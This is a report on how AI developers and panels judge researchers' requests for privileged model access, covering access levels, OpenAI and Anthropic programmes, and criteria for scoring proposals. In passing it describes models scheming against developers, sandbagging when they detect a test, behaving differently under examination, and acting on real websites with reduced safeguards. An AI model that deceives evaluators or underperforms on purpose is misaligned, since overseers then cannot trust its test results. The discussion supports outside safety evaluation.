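# How requests for privileged access to AI models are reviewed: proposals, panels and scoring

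## Privileged access and why requests for it are judged

The companies that train the most capable AI models sell the use of them through chat products and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its reply. Some researchers need more than a customer gets, such as an unreleased version of a model, a version without safeguards, a record of its reasoning, or free use on a scale they cannot pay for. Privileged access covers all of these, and any other access to a model, or to information about it, beyond what an ordinary paying customer gets. The developer, the company that trains the model and controls access to it, usually decides who receives privileged access. Public bodies and independent panels make comparable decisions about computing time and about data that companies hold.

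Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build such systems: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during use inside the company, and someone would notice if the model reasoned about subversion. An outside team that wants to find out whether a model deceives its testers cannot check the last claim from the model's answers. It needs the raw chain of thought, the unedited text a model writes while reasoning, which developers normally hide from users and few outsiders read. According to the notes to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen on the podcast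 The Cognitive Revolution, a colleague guesses that Schoen has read more of it than anyone else.

OpenAI itself decides whether outside testers need deeper access to its models and what that access covers. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers by default receive models that are ready for the public, and deeper access comes "when the evaluations necessitate it". On those terms, OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to chains of thought, which let them spot cases of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it detects a test. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had read the assignment as covering "one part of one model's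 training", as EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI calls that description a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

### Kinds of access, from shallow to deep

The shallowest kind of access is equivalent to money. API credits give researchers free use of models that anyone can pay to use, and most open programmes for academics offer them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes open to academic or non-profit researchers in September 2026. Six gave out credits, two gave seats on a subscription plan, one gave computing time and one gave a mixture.

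Early access lets a researcher test a model before its release, while the results can still affect the decision to release it. Its value depends on how early it comes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators of two Claude models in 2025 had about a week. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

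Versions with fewer safeguards let evaluators see what a model can do when it would otherwise refuse. A developer can switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or supply a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. For two of its 2025 releases, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it helped. Raw chains of thought complement such tests by helping evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back.

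Fine-tuning means further training on the researcher's own data, and it can bring out behaviour that ordinary questions do not. Access to the model's internals goes deeper. These include its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, and its gradients, which indicate how a change in each parameter would change the result. Access can also take the form of internal documents and conversations with staff. In a limited example, OpenAI once attested to the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An embedded assessor has far more access, as an outside evaluator who works inside a developer on agreed questions and can use some internal systems.

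Charnock and colleagues arranged most of this into three access levels, which combine use of the model, information about it, and time.

| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers before release, snapshots from training, helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal test results, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
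| AL2, grey-box | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control of how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed test methods and settings for tools | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | AL2 plus full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the researcher defines, full access to the filters | AL2 plus full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

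They match the levels to three standards in the Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They consider AL1 the minimum, AL2 the state of the art and AL3 experimental, because as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. They based the levels on public information, so private arrangements may go further.

The scheme is less settled than the table makes it look. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels but places raw chains of thought at AL2. The team that wants to test for deception is therefore asking for the minimum any serious evaluator should have under the table's scheme, but for something a developer might reasonably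 withhold under the study's. The levels also rank how far a researcher can see into a model, which is a poor guide to how much harm the access could do, since a helpful-only model is at the lowest level even though it is the version a criminal would most want.

### Which research needs which access

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), the most careful attempt to match access to research, draws on interviews with 12 researchers and a review of model access in 66 AI safety papers published since 2020. Thirty-two of the papers used models that the researchers or their organisation had built, 22 used openly downloadable models, and six used only an API. Of the 18 papers by academics, one used an internal model.

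The access researchers needed varied sharply by field. Research on evaluation, meaning tests of what models can do and how they behave, mostly required putting many questions to a model. Almost three quarters of the 19 alignment papers, which tried to make models behave as users want, involved fine-tuning, and none relied on an API. Work on robustness, a model's resistance to attack and to unfamiliar inputs, also relied on fine-tuning, along with output probabilities and gradients. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, required the most access. Researchers needed to inspect and alter activations and parameters, and one told the interviewer that "you'd need everything".

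The count of papers is biased, and the interviews partly correct for this. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, which favours people with inside access. The count also misses projects that nobody could start. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that the availability of access decided which projects they took on. Some dropped work on abilities that appear only in the largest models, because the best downloadable models did not show them reliably enough to study. Cost was a problem even when researchers only needed to prompt a model and read its answers. A doctoral student said that experiments large enough for statistical significance became expensive without credits.

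The 2023 classification does not include raw chains of thought, because it predates models that reason at length in text their users cannot see. Its finding that evaluators could manage with only questions and answers is also less convincing now, as some of the interviewees expected, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research argues that a model able to deceive could look harmless under examination and behave differently in use, so evaluators need white-box access. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells and conducts such evaluations, but the problem it describes is plausible and has no obvious remedy in a test made only of questions and answers.

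### Why developers ration access

The most obvious reason to judge requests is the risk of misuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, and that leaked knowledge of how to get past a filter would help attackers. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories, including model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose. Access can also cause harm without malicious intent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had acted on real websites and services during cybersecurity tests at two outside partners, and it promised to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards.

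Privileged access can also expose trade secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and parts of its design. Bucknall and Trager observed that the size alone can be sensitive, because it gives competitors a target to build towards. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Sharing details of the training data raises legal as well as commercial difficulties.

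Granting access also takes work. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts, negotiate confidentiality, watch for misuse and answer questions, and the people with the experience to do this are often busy. Usage costs money as well. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, one participant suggested that companies like to keep special access quiet because other groups would start pestering them for the same. Another replied that refusing those groups takes very little effort.

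Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk. A developer can keep the model on its own servers, issue accounts that expire, split duties between people and appoint one member of staff to deal with evaluators. They think developers could already provide AL2. Their case rests largely on practice in other industries, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where inspectors routinely see confidential material. This is reasonable evidence that document rooms and expiring accounts work, but weaker evidence about gradients, which nobody has yet tried to share in this way.

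These reasons differ from the scarcity of computing time. A supercomputer has a fixed number of hours in a year, and an hour that one project uses is unavailable to the others. The committee that grants allocations (fixed amounts of a shared resource for single projects) must therefore rank its applicants, and it will turn away good proposals because better ones exist. Raw chains of thought do not run out, however many teams read them. A developer can judge each proposal separately, by whether its likely benefit exceeds the risk and trouble it brings, and could in principle approve every proposal that meets this standard.

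In practice the contrast is less clear. Credits use the developer's servers, and staff time is limited, just as supercomputer time is. Each new account also adds risk by giving an attacker another way in. A commenter on the forum post thought this tolerable as long as far fewer outsiders than employees had access, say a fifth as many. If a developer sets such a limit, places become scarce, and its reviewers will also be ranking requests.

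### Judging the person and judging the project

Reviewers consider whether a person can be trusted with access and whether their project justifies it. Bucknall and Trager recommended deeper access for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes loosening or tightening access according to a model's capability, would likewise reserve the most capable systems for "vetted organizations and purposes".

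Reviewers need different evidence to decide whether to trust an applicant and whether a project is worth admitting. Trust depends on identity, employer, security arrangements and past conduct, and a developer that has checked these once can rely on the check for some time. The project's worth has to be judged for each proposal, by asking whether the question matters, whether the method could answer it, and whether the work needs the access requested or could be done with shallower access. Excellence on one count does not make up for failure on the other. A pointless experiment from a well-known laboratory adds risk without benefit, and a brilliant design from a team that cannot keep its passwords safe may do more harm than good.

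Rules about who may apply are easier to write down than rules about which projects are worth supporting. Of the ten programmes that Lavinda examined, nine stated who was eligible and five admitted only certain types of institution. Seven published no measure of use or results, so an outsider has little way to tell whether the projects those programmes supported were worthwhile. In merit review, people who know the field judge a project's worth by assessing the quality of its proposal.

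It is not always clear what the project is. The forum post is mostly about access to *use* a strong model so that outside safety groups can speed up their own work, which one commenter distinguished from access to *study* a model. A request to study a model comes with a hypothesis and a method that a reviewer can examine, but a request to use one may describe little more than an organisation and its aims, in which case judging the project becomes much like judging the people.

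### Routes to a decision

Researchers can probe a public model without asking anyone, but NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government report, lists claims for breach of contract or copyright among the main risks to them. Those who do ask have four routes. The first is to apply to the developer, whose own employees usually decide, which is called staff review. The second is to wait for an invitation and negotiate the terms, as the four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* did. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described that programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive had promised. The third is to submit a proposal to a public allocation panel, such as the one for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence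 Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, which grants computing time. The fourth is to apply to an independent panel, whose members are chosen by, and answerable to, someone other than the company that holds the resource.

However, only the developer holds the raw chains of thought. Even if an outside panel judges the deception study excellent, the team will not get to read them unless the developer has agreed beforehand to honour the panel's decision.

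## How developers' own programmes handle an application

Researchers can often start a request to a developer by filling in a form. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run standing programmes for researchers. Both publish enough for an outsider to follow an application from the form to the decision, but it is harder to find out why a given application succeeds.

### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

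Suppose a doctoral student wants to measure how often a model changes its answers when a question looks like a test. Anyone can pay to use the model, so the student only needs money to ask it a large number of questions. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credits for research on the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. It particularly wants to hear from early-stage researchers and people with little funding.

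Applicants must first be eligible. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the programme to people with an active affiliation to a university or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that will spend the credits on research rather than ordinary operations. Applicants must also live in a country where OpenAI sells its API.

The application requires little writing. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, the student creates an account with SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside platform, and describes the research question and the planned use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI also suggests topics in two descriptions of the programme, both of which include alignment, fairness, social impact and misuse. The call on its grants site adds robustness and interpretability, while the application page adds economic impacts, human-AI interaction and work with images, audio and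 video. The invitation to interpretability researchers is odd, since credits for a public API do not provide the access to a model's internals that most of their work needs.

OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, in March, June, September and December. Its reviewers check whether the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and whether the applicant and institution are genuine, to guard against fraud. OpenAI does not mention checking whether the proposed method could answer the research question. Omitting such a check may be sensible for a $1,000 grant, because a full specialist review could cost more than the award.

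The student receives the decision by email. According to OpenAI's grants site, the credits arrive within four weeks of the decision, but its other pages list four to six weeks. A student who applied in early April would wait for the June review and then for the credits, and could begin work in late July or August, about four months after applying. Someone who applies just before a review waits roughly half as long.

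The credits last 12 months and work only with OpenAI's publicly available models, not with unreleased models or versions without safeguards. OpenAI will not extend the credits or transfer them to a new university if the student changes jobs. A student who needs more must apply again and report progress. OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and a student whose account is suspended over safety research must appeal through the ordinary help centre.

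The programme still seems to be open. OpenAI reopened it in February 2025 after making changes, and in late July 2026 R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* described it as one of the company's current offers.

### Anthropic's two credit programmes

Anthropic first took applications by email. In *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* (2024), it asked researchers for their institution, role, online profiles, relevant work and two or three sentences about their plan, and promised to reply within a few business days. The External Researcher Access Program later replaced this with a form, and Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month. The programme gives free credits for research on AI safety and alignment but does not cover nonpublic or experimental models.

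Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications each month, a volume that makes close reading of every plan unlikely. If ten people spent an eight-hour day reading 2,000 applications, each application would get less than two and a half minutes. Anthropic does not publish how many people read the applications, how long the reading takes, or whether software sorts them first.

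The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in July 2025 that the awards were $1,000, sometimes more. The programme still appears to be running, since Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API?* directs alignment researchers to it.

Far more money is available for using Claude to do science. Anthropic offers researchers at research institutions up to $20,000 in credits for six months, with a monthly review, according to its help page for the AI for Science program. *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of a larger programme, raises the limit to $50,000 per project and opens eligibility to any researcher. The two pages differ on whether applicants need an institutional affiliation, so an independent scientist cannot be sure of being eligible.

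Anthropic lists four criteria for applications: scientific merit, potential impact, technical feasibility and biosecurity. Its explanation of scientific merit refers to the team's credentials and institutional affiliation, so this criterion partly assesses the applicants, though its name seems to refer to the project. AiNews reported in 2025 that an internal team, including subject experts, would evaluate the applications.

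The official rules, last updated by Anthropic on 25 August 2026, resemble those of a prize competition, with "entries", "winning applications" and a section on judging. Anthropic promises to choose researchers through "an objective evaluation of their application responses". It also assesses applications for biosecurity, checking whether the work could speed up harmful uses. The credits go to the highest-scoring eligible applications. However, the rules also leave the choice of winners to Anthropic's "sole discretion", make all judging decisions final, and let the company disqualify any application that raises compliance concerns.

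A company can score every application by the same method and still keep the final say on who is eligible, so these provisions do not strictly contradict one another. But the rules do not specify a scale, weights, a minimum score or the number of reviewers, so applicants cannot check that the evaluation was objective. They also leave unclear whether the biosecurity assessment is pass-or-fail or counts towards the total score. Anthropic bars its staff and their families from applying, which prevents one kind of favouritism, but it sets no rule for reviewers who are asked to judge a competitor's collaborator or a critic of the company.

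Winners must answer the first notification within five business days, and Anthropic may require them to sign a statement of compliance and a publicity and liability release within 14 days. They must also take part in surveys and interviews, and they allow Anthropic to use their names and photographs in advertising. Unsuccessful applicants receive no individual reply.

### The early-access call of December 2024

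In December 2024, OpenAI used an open call to offer access closer to what the team testing for deception needs. *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to work with OpenAI's next models before release. They could build tests for dangerous abilities, or controlled demonstrations of serious harm that widely used models could not yet cause. OpenAI's examples included tests for scheming.

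Applications to OpenAI's programme closed on 10 January 2025, less than six weeks after the call opened. OpenAI told applicants that the programme did not replace its formal safety testing. In the call, it did not name selection criteria, reviewers or a decision date, or promise raw chains of thought. The programme still matters as a precedent because it shows that a developer can offer unreleased models to people it has not already picked.

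### How researchers reach deeper access

The application route changes as the access becomes more dangerous, and biology shows this most clearly. Standard safeguards block many questions that honest biologists ask, because the answers could also help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service, which answers such questions in more detail but still blocks material connected with weapons. Only institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI are eligible, and they request an application from their account representative. OpenAI then considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, and it monitors them afterwards.

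OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives free API use of GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to teams working on defences such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and medical countermeasures. Applications are open to academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated groups and to small and medium-sized companies. The public application form has 14 boxes of up to 2,500 characters each, enough for nearly 6,000 words in all. Applicants describe the people, the plan, the budget at different levels of funding, and how they will share the results. Separate sections cover biosecurity, access control and the team's readiness. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and gives no detailed feedback on those it rejects, but applicants may revise and resubmit.

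Anthropic is arranging its own version with the US government. For now, researchers in biology and chemistry can use only its Opus models, because the newer Fable models block professional biology and drug-development questions. A separate access programme will let life-science professionals use its Mythos-class models, and the first participants have enrolled. Anthropic has not yet explained how to join.

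The table sets the programmes side by side. "Undisclosed" means that the developer's public description of the programme does not give the information.

| Programme | What it grants | Who may apply | What applicants write | Who decides | How long it takes | Reasons and award lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models, valid 12 months | Researchers at universities and research organisations; nonprofits doing research | Research question and planned use of products | OpenAI; reviewers undisclosed | Quarterly review, then up to 6 weeks | Email notice; reasons and award list undisclosed |
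| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits for public models, about $1,000 in 2025 | Safety and alignment researchers | Details of team and topic | Anthropic; reviewers undisclosed | Monthly review; time to a reply undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any researcher, by the August 2026 announcement | Details of team and project | Anthropic, in its sole discretion | Monthly review; time to a reply undisclosed | No reply to unsuccessful applicants; Anthropic may publish winners' names but need not |
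| OpenAI early access (closed) | Unreleased models | Safety and security researchers | Undisclosed | OpenAI; reviewers undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI life science special access | A less restricted service | Selected institutions with service agreements | An application requested from the account representative; contents undisclosed | OpenAI; reviewers undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
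| OpenAI Rosalind Biodefense Program | Free API use of GPT-Rosalind | Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams; smaller companies | Up to 14 long answers, including biosecurity and security | OpenAI; reviewers undisclosed | Rolling review; time to a reply undisclosed | No detailed feedback; award list undisclosed |

### Open calls and private relationships

The table suggests that anyone qualified may apply for free use of public models, while deeper access depends on an existing relationship with the company. Much of the evidence fits this pattern. Anthropic tells AI for Science applicants that it reserves nonpublic models for a very limited number of pre-release testing partnerships. In *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic describes letting three partner groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, study roughly 250,000 conversations between users and Claude, subject to Anthropic's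 limited rights to review what they wrote. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's only example of deep access at Anthropic was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, who had received employee-level access. The institute's source was a comment on an internet forum.

In one of the largest recent offers, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) pointed out that the programme does not meet the main request of people who study AI itself, which is for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training data. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting the weights helps prevent misuse.

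There are exceptions, though. The early-access call offered unreleased models to strangers, and the Rosalind form offers a specialised biology model to teams that may never have dealt with OpenAI. Some deeper access is also for sale. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI sold a form of fine-tuning through its public API in 2025, and Anthropic offers fine-tuning in preview through Amazon's cloud service. Three developers in the institute's comparison, DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI, had published the weights of their leading models, which gives everyone deeper access than any application to OpenAI or Anthropic could.

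The pattern holds for closed models but weakens where a developer has a particular reason to want outsiders' work. OpenAI wanted new tests for its reasoning models and wants applications in biodefence, and in both cases it chose the subject and opened an application form. It has no comparable standing form for a team that chooses its own question and needs raw chains of thought. The evidence probably understates the role of relationships, since private arrangements, unlike open calls, may leave no public record.

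### How openly developers describe their procedures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. One question covers credits for researchers. To earn the point, a company has to publish where to apply, explicit criteria for choosing recipients, and a policy of giving a transparent decision within a stated and reasonable time. Five companies earned it: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer.

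OpenAI did not receive the point, although its pages gave an address, an amount and a review timetable. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, stated that OpenAI had disclosed neither its criteria nor its policy on timing. The centre's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awarded Anthropic the point because it had a form, named alignment researchers and safety research as its target, and evaluated submissions on the first Monday of the month.

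The two companies differ less than those scores imply. OpenAI also listed its preferred subjects and the months of its reviews. Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of the month, but this doesn't commit it to answering by a certain date. OpenAI's FAQ now describes what its reviewers check and how long the credits take to arrive, so it might well earn the point today. Neither company publishes anything that would let an applicant predict which of two relevant proposals it would choose.

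A company can also earn the point by disclosing that it gives no credits. That may help explain why the index lists Meta as having a disclosed procedure while the Future of Life Institute found no support programme there. Another possible reason is that the institute was looking mainly for help to safety researchers and may have ignored more general offers.

The index has a separate question about specialised access, which includes early, subsidised or deeper access. A company must disclose whether it provides any, and roughly how many users have it in universities, industry, nonprofits and government. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed this. OpenAI had named several outside testers, but the scorers could not tell whether the list was complete. Anthropic named the US and UK government institutes that had tested Claude 4 early, but declined to count the customers with early access because it did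 not see how their number reflected its responsibility. A count by sector would show whether a company had chosen any academics, though it would reveal little about how carefully the company chooses. The index requires only one significant figure.

These scores describe flagship models as of May 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Researchers compiled the other companies' reports from public material. Two scorers judged each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, which suggests that the questions are clear enough to score consistently, though the OpenAI and Anthropic scores show how much can depend on whether an answer is read strictly or generously.

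For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. "Supporting External Safety Research" is one of four indicators in the existential safety category, in which Anthropic and OpenAI received D+, Google DeepMind D, and the other six companies F. The graders chose their own weights for the indicators, so these grades don't measure how well a company supports outside research, let alone how it handles applications. The institute's 2025 comparison of seven companies is more informative. It found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had programmes giving credits to safety researchers, and it found no mentoring or funding of any kind from DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI.

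### The case for staff review

In every programme in the table, the developer's employees make the final decision. They know the model in a way that outsiders would struggle to match. An employee can tell whether a project needs an unreleased version or would work just as well with a public one, and whether a release next month will make the experiment pointless. To review an application for early access, an outsider would first have to learn about a product that the company has not announced.

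Security is another reason to have employees review applications. A proposal that explains how to get dangerous biological information out of a model is itself sensitive, and each additional reader could leak it. The company can also see an applicant's past use of its systems. Anthropic's trust and safety team already acts when the rate of policy violations on an account passes a threshold, and OpenAI uses its review to catch false identities.

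Developers are also reasonably reluctant to let outsiders decide which risks they take. If a researcher with a less restricted model causes harm, the developer will have to answer for it to regulators and the public, and possibly in court, while members of an outside panel would probably face few of the consequences. Anthropic's agreement with the researchers it supports limits its liability to them to the value of their credits or $1,000, whichever is less, but that agreement would not bind other people injured by the research.

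Speed is the weakest of the usual arguments for staff review. When researchers applied to Anthropic by email, it could promise an answer in a few business days, and employees can still move quickly for a partner they know. But the open programmes now run on monthly or quarterly cycles, and OpenAI's quarterly cycle can take four months from application to credits. Staff review may still be faster than assembling a panel, but the high volume of applications has removed much of that advantage.

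### The case against it

The main objection is that the company chooses who examines its own product. OpenAI's reviewers check whether a proposal fits the company's research priorities, so even an honest reviewer will pass over questions the company has not thought to ask. Mozilla Foundation's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* argues that outside scrutiny helps users, regulators and the public trust that someone has tested a model rigorously. If the developer selects researchers by undisclosed criteria, they can provide only part of that assurance, however good their work is. The arrangement is under the most strain when a proposal might embarrass the company, a case discussed later in this report.

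Outsiders also cannot detect reviewers' mistakes, such as favouring famous universities, turning away critics or reading too fast, because the programmes publish neither rejected applications nor success rates. Anthropic's emphasis on credentials could favour established teams and still select the best science, but no public information shows whether it does either. Rejected applicants who suspect unfairness have little recourse. Under the AI for Science rules, decisions are final and Anthropic may cancel the programme at any time.

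How much this matters depends on what the researcher can get elsewhere. Anthropic points out that applicants who cannot wait for the monthly review can buy credits in the meantime. A mistaken refusal costs the doctoral student up to $1,000, which is painful, but the student can find the money elsewhere. The team testing for deception has no alternative, so a refusal ends its project. Staff review is therefore easiest to defend for credits and hardest for the deep access that developers grant with the least explanation.

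A developer could have its own employees decide every application and still publish the number of applications and awards, the kinds of institution that received awards, and a short reason for each refusal. Security might justify withholding some names in biology or cybersecurity, but it does not explain why a programme that gives $1,000 of credits for public models keeps its success rate private. Amazon and IBM already disclose how many users in each sector have specialised access.

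## Criteria and scores: scientific merit, safety relevance and risk

Reviewers of a request for privileged access need to judge whether the research is good science, whether it is relevant to safety, whether the team can carry it out, whether the work needs access this deep, and how much harm the access could do. They also need a rule for combining these judgments into one decision. Developers rarely publish much about their criteria or this rule, but two recent grant programmes have published more than most.

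Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes the weights of its Inkling models, gives safety researchers free use of Tinker, its fine-tuning service. According to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, awards can reach $50,000 in credits. Applicants had until 25 September 2026 to send a one-page summary, CVs for everyone involved and contact details, and the company promised to review proposals within a week of the deadline. Its *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria: relevance, feasibility, construct validity, and a combined criterion of simplicity and generality.

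Anthropic has set aside $5 million for independent research into how AI affects users' wellbeing. Grantees receive money, model access and technical help, and they publish their tests for any developer to use. Anthropic asked for short applications by 21 September and said it would invite the best applicants to write full proposals by 5 October, so most applicants don't have to write a long document. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* lists 14 qualities and seven common flaws. It offers guidance without points or weights, but it gives applicants an unusually clear idea of what reviewers consider good work.

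### Scientific merit

Scientific merit covers how valuable a study's findings would be and how sound its method is. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO), which awards time on American radio telescopes by competition, wants the proposals "most valuable for the advancement of scientific knowledge". NRAO's *SRP Chair Review Instructions* tell reviewers to consider well-reasoned but unconventional ideas carefully, and not to favour safe projects with modest results.

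The merit of an AI evaluation depends largely on measurement. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the quality, or construct, that a researcher wants to measure, such as deceptiveness or harm to wellbeing. Thinking Machines sensibly applies this criterion only to proposals for evaluations, because a study of a model's inner workings may have no pass rate to validate.

Suppose the team testing for deception proposes to ask a model trick questions and have a second copy of the model rate how deceptive the answers are. Reviewers following Anthropic's guidance would fault the proposal because the team has not defined deception, the model is grading a copy of itself, and nobody has checked the grades against human judgment. A stronger proposal might define deception as a lower score on a task when the model has read that a high score will lead to restrictions. The team would run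 the same task without that warning, have experts label a sample of transcripts, and report how often the experts and the automatic grader agreed.

Anthropic also wants tests to detect opposite kinds of failure. A chatbot can harm a distressed user by going along with a request, and it can let a user down by refusing a harmless one. Similarly, the deception team's test could miss a lying model or flag an honest one. A proposal that measures only missed lies will reward a test that flags every model, while one that measures only false alarms will reward a test that flags none.

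Reviewers can use simple arithmetic to check whether a sample is large enough. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns of conversation and at least 1,000 for simpler ones. If a model fails 20% of 100 independent items, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points for 1,000 items. A test with 100 items therefore cannot reliably distinguish a model that fails 20% of the time from one that fails 25%, while a test with 1,000 usually can.

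### Safety relevance

For both open-weight and closed-weight models, Thinking Machines judges how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety. Directness matters because almost any study of a language model has some connection with safety, and weak applications rely on that general connection.

A strong application identifies a decision that the result could change. One claim that Apollo Research thinks developers should be able to make is that someone would notice if a model reasoned about subverting them. The deception team could explain which result would refute that claim. A reviewer can then ask what the developer would do in response to each possible result. If it would do the same thing whatever the team found, the study has little safety relevance, even if it is good science.

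A proposal can score high on scientific merit and low on safety relevance, or the reverse. An elegant study of how a model does arithmetic may deserve top marks for merit and low marks for relevance, while a crude test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen may deserve the opposite scores.

### Feasibility

Thinking Machines defines feasibility as the likelihood that the project will succeed, given its plan, resources and team. It asks for CVs, so this criterion also assesses the applicants, and a hurried reviewer may rely on a famous laboratory's reputation instead of checking that the plan is good. Unknown researchers can counter this by including a small pilot on a public model, an estimate of the number of queries and their cost, and an account of what they will learn if the main experiment fails.

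Reviewing a request draws on both specialists, who can say whether a method is likely to work, and the developer's staff, who know what their systems can supply. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) divides the work this way, with its own staff checking technical feasibility and outside scientists judging merit.

Feasibility also conflicts with ambition. The projects most likely to succeed are often those with predictable results, so a programme that weights feasibility heavily will tend to fund them.

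### Need for this depth of access

Neither grant programme has a criterion for whether applicants need deep access, probably because each offers all its grantees much the same thing. Astronomers have long faced a similar question. NRAO lets reviewers consider whether archived data would do, whether the applicants have chosen the right instruments, and whether the result is worth the time requested. It notes that a goal may justify four hours of telescope time but not 80.

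The equivalent for a developer is to compare the access requested with the next shallower kind. Applicants make a stronger case by describing what the shallower access would miss than by saying that full access would give the fullest picture. The deception team, for example, could explain that it would miss signs in the raw chain of thought that the model was holding back. Deeper access is not always better, though. Anthropic warns researchers who study risk in a consumer chatbot not to test the model through the API, since the chatbot and the API model may behave differently.

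Reviewers can grant part of a request they think is excessive, so this criterion is more useful for setting the terms of access than for ranking proposals. But cutting every request on principle would be a mistake. Charnock and colleagues point out that wider access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and a study with too little access may wrongly reassure people.

### Risk of misuse

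The last criterion covers how likely the access is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. A strong answer states who will hold the credentials, where the team will store the outputs, when the accounts will close, and which details the team will leave out of its publications, rather than just assuring the reviewers that the team is responsible.

Thinking Machines does not list misuse among its four criteria, although it suggests projects on adversarial fine-tuning, which removes a model's safeguards. This is possibly because the company already publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can try this without a grant. That reasoning would not apply to a helpful-only version of a closed model, where the developer's decision about who gets access is the main protection against misuse.

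### Three ways to combine the scores

A gate is a minimum that a proposal must meet to be accepted, however good the rest of it is. In a weighted sum, reviewers multiply each score by a number that expresses the criterion's importance and add the results, so strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. In a product, they multiply the scores, so a low score reduces the result much more.

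The table applies these methods to three invented proposals, with scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The weights are listed in the order merit, safety relevance, feasibility.

| | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | 5 | 3 | 4 | |
| Safety relevance | 3 | 5 | 4 | |
| Feasibility | 4 | 4 | 2 | |
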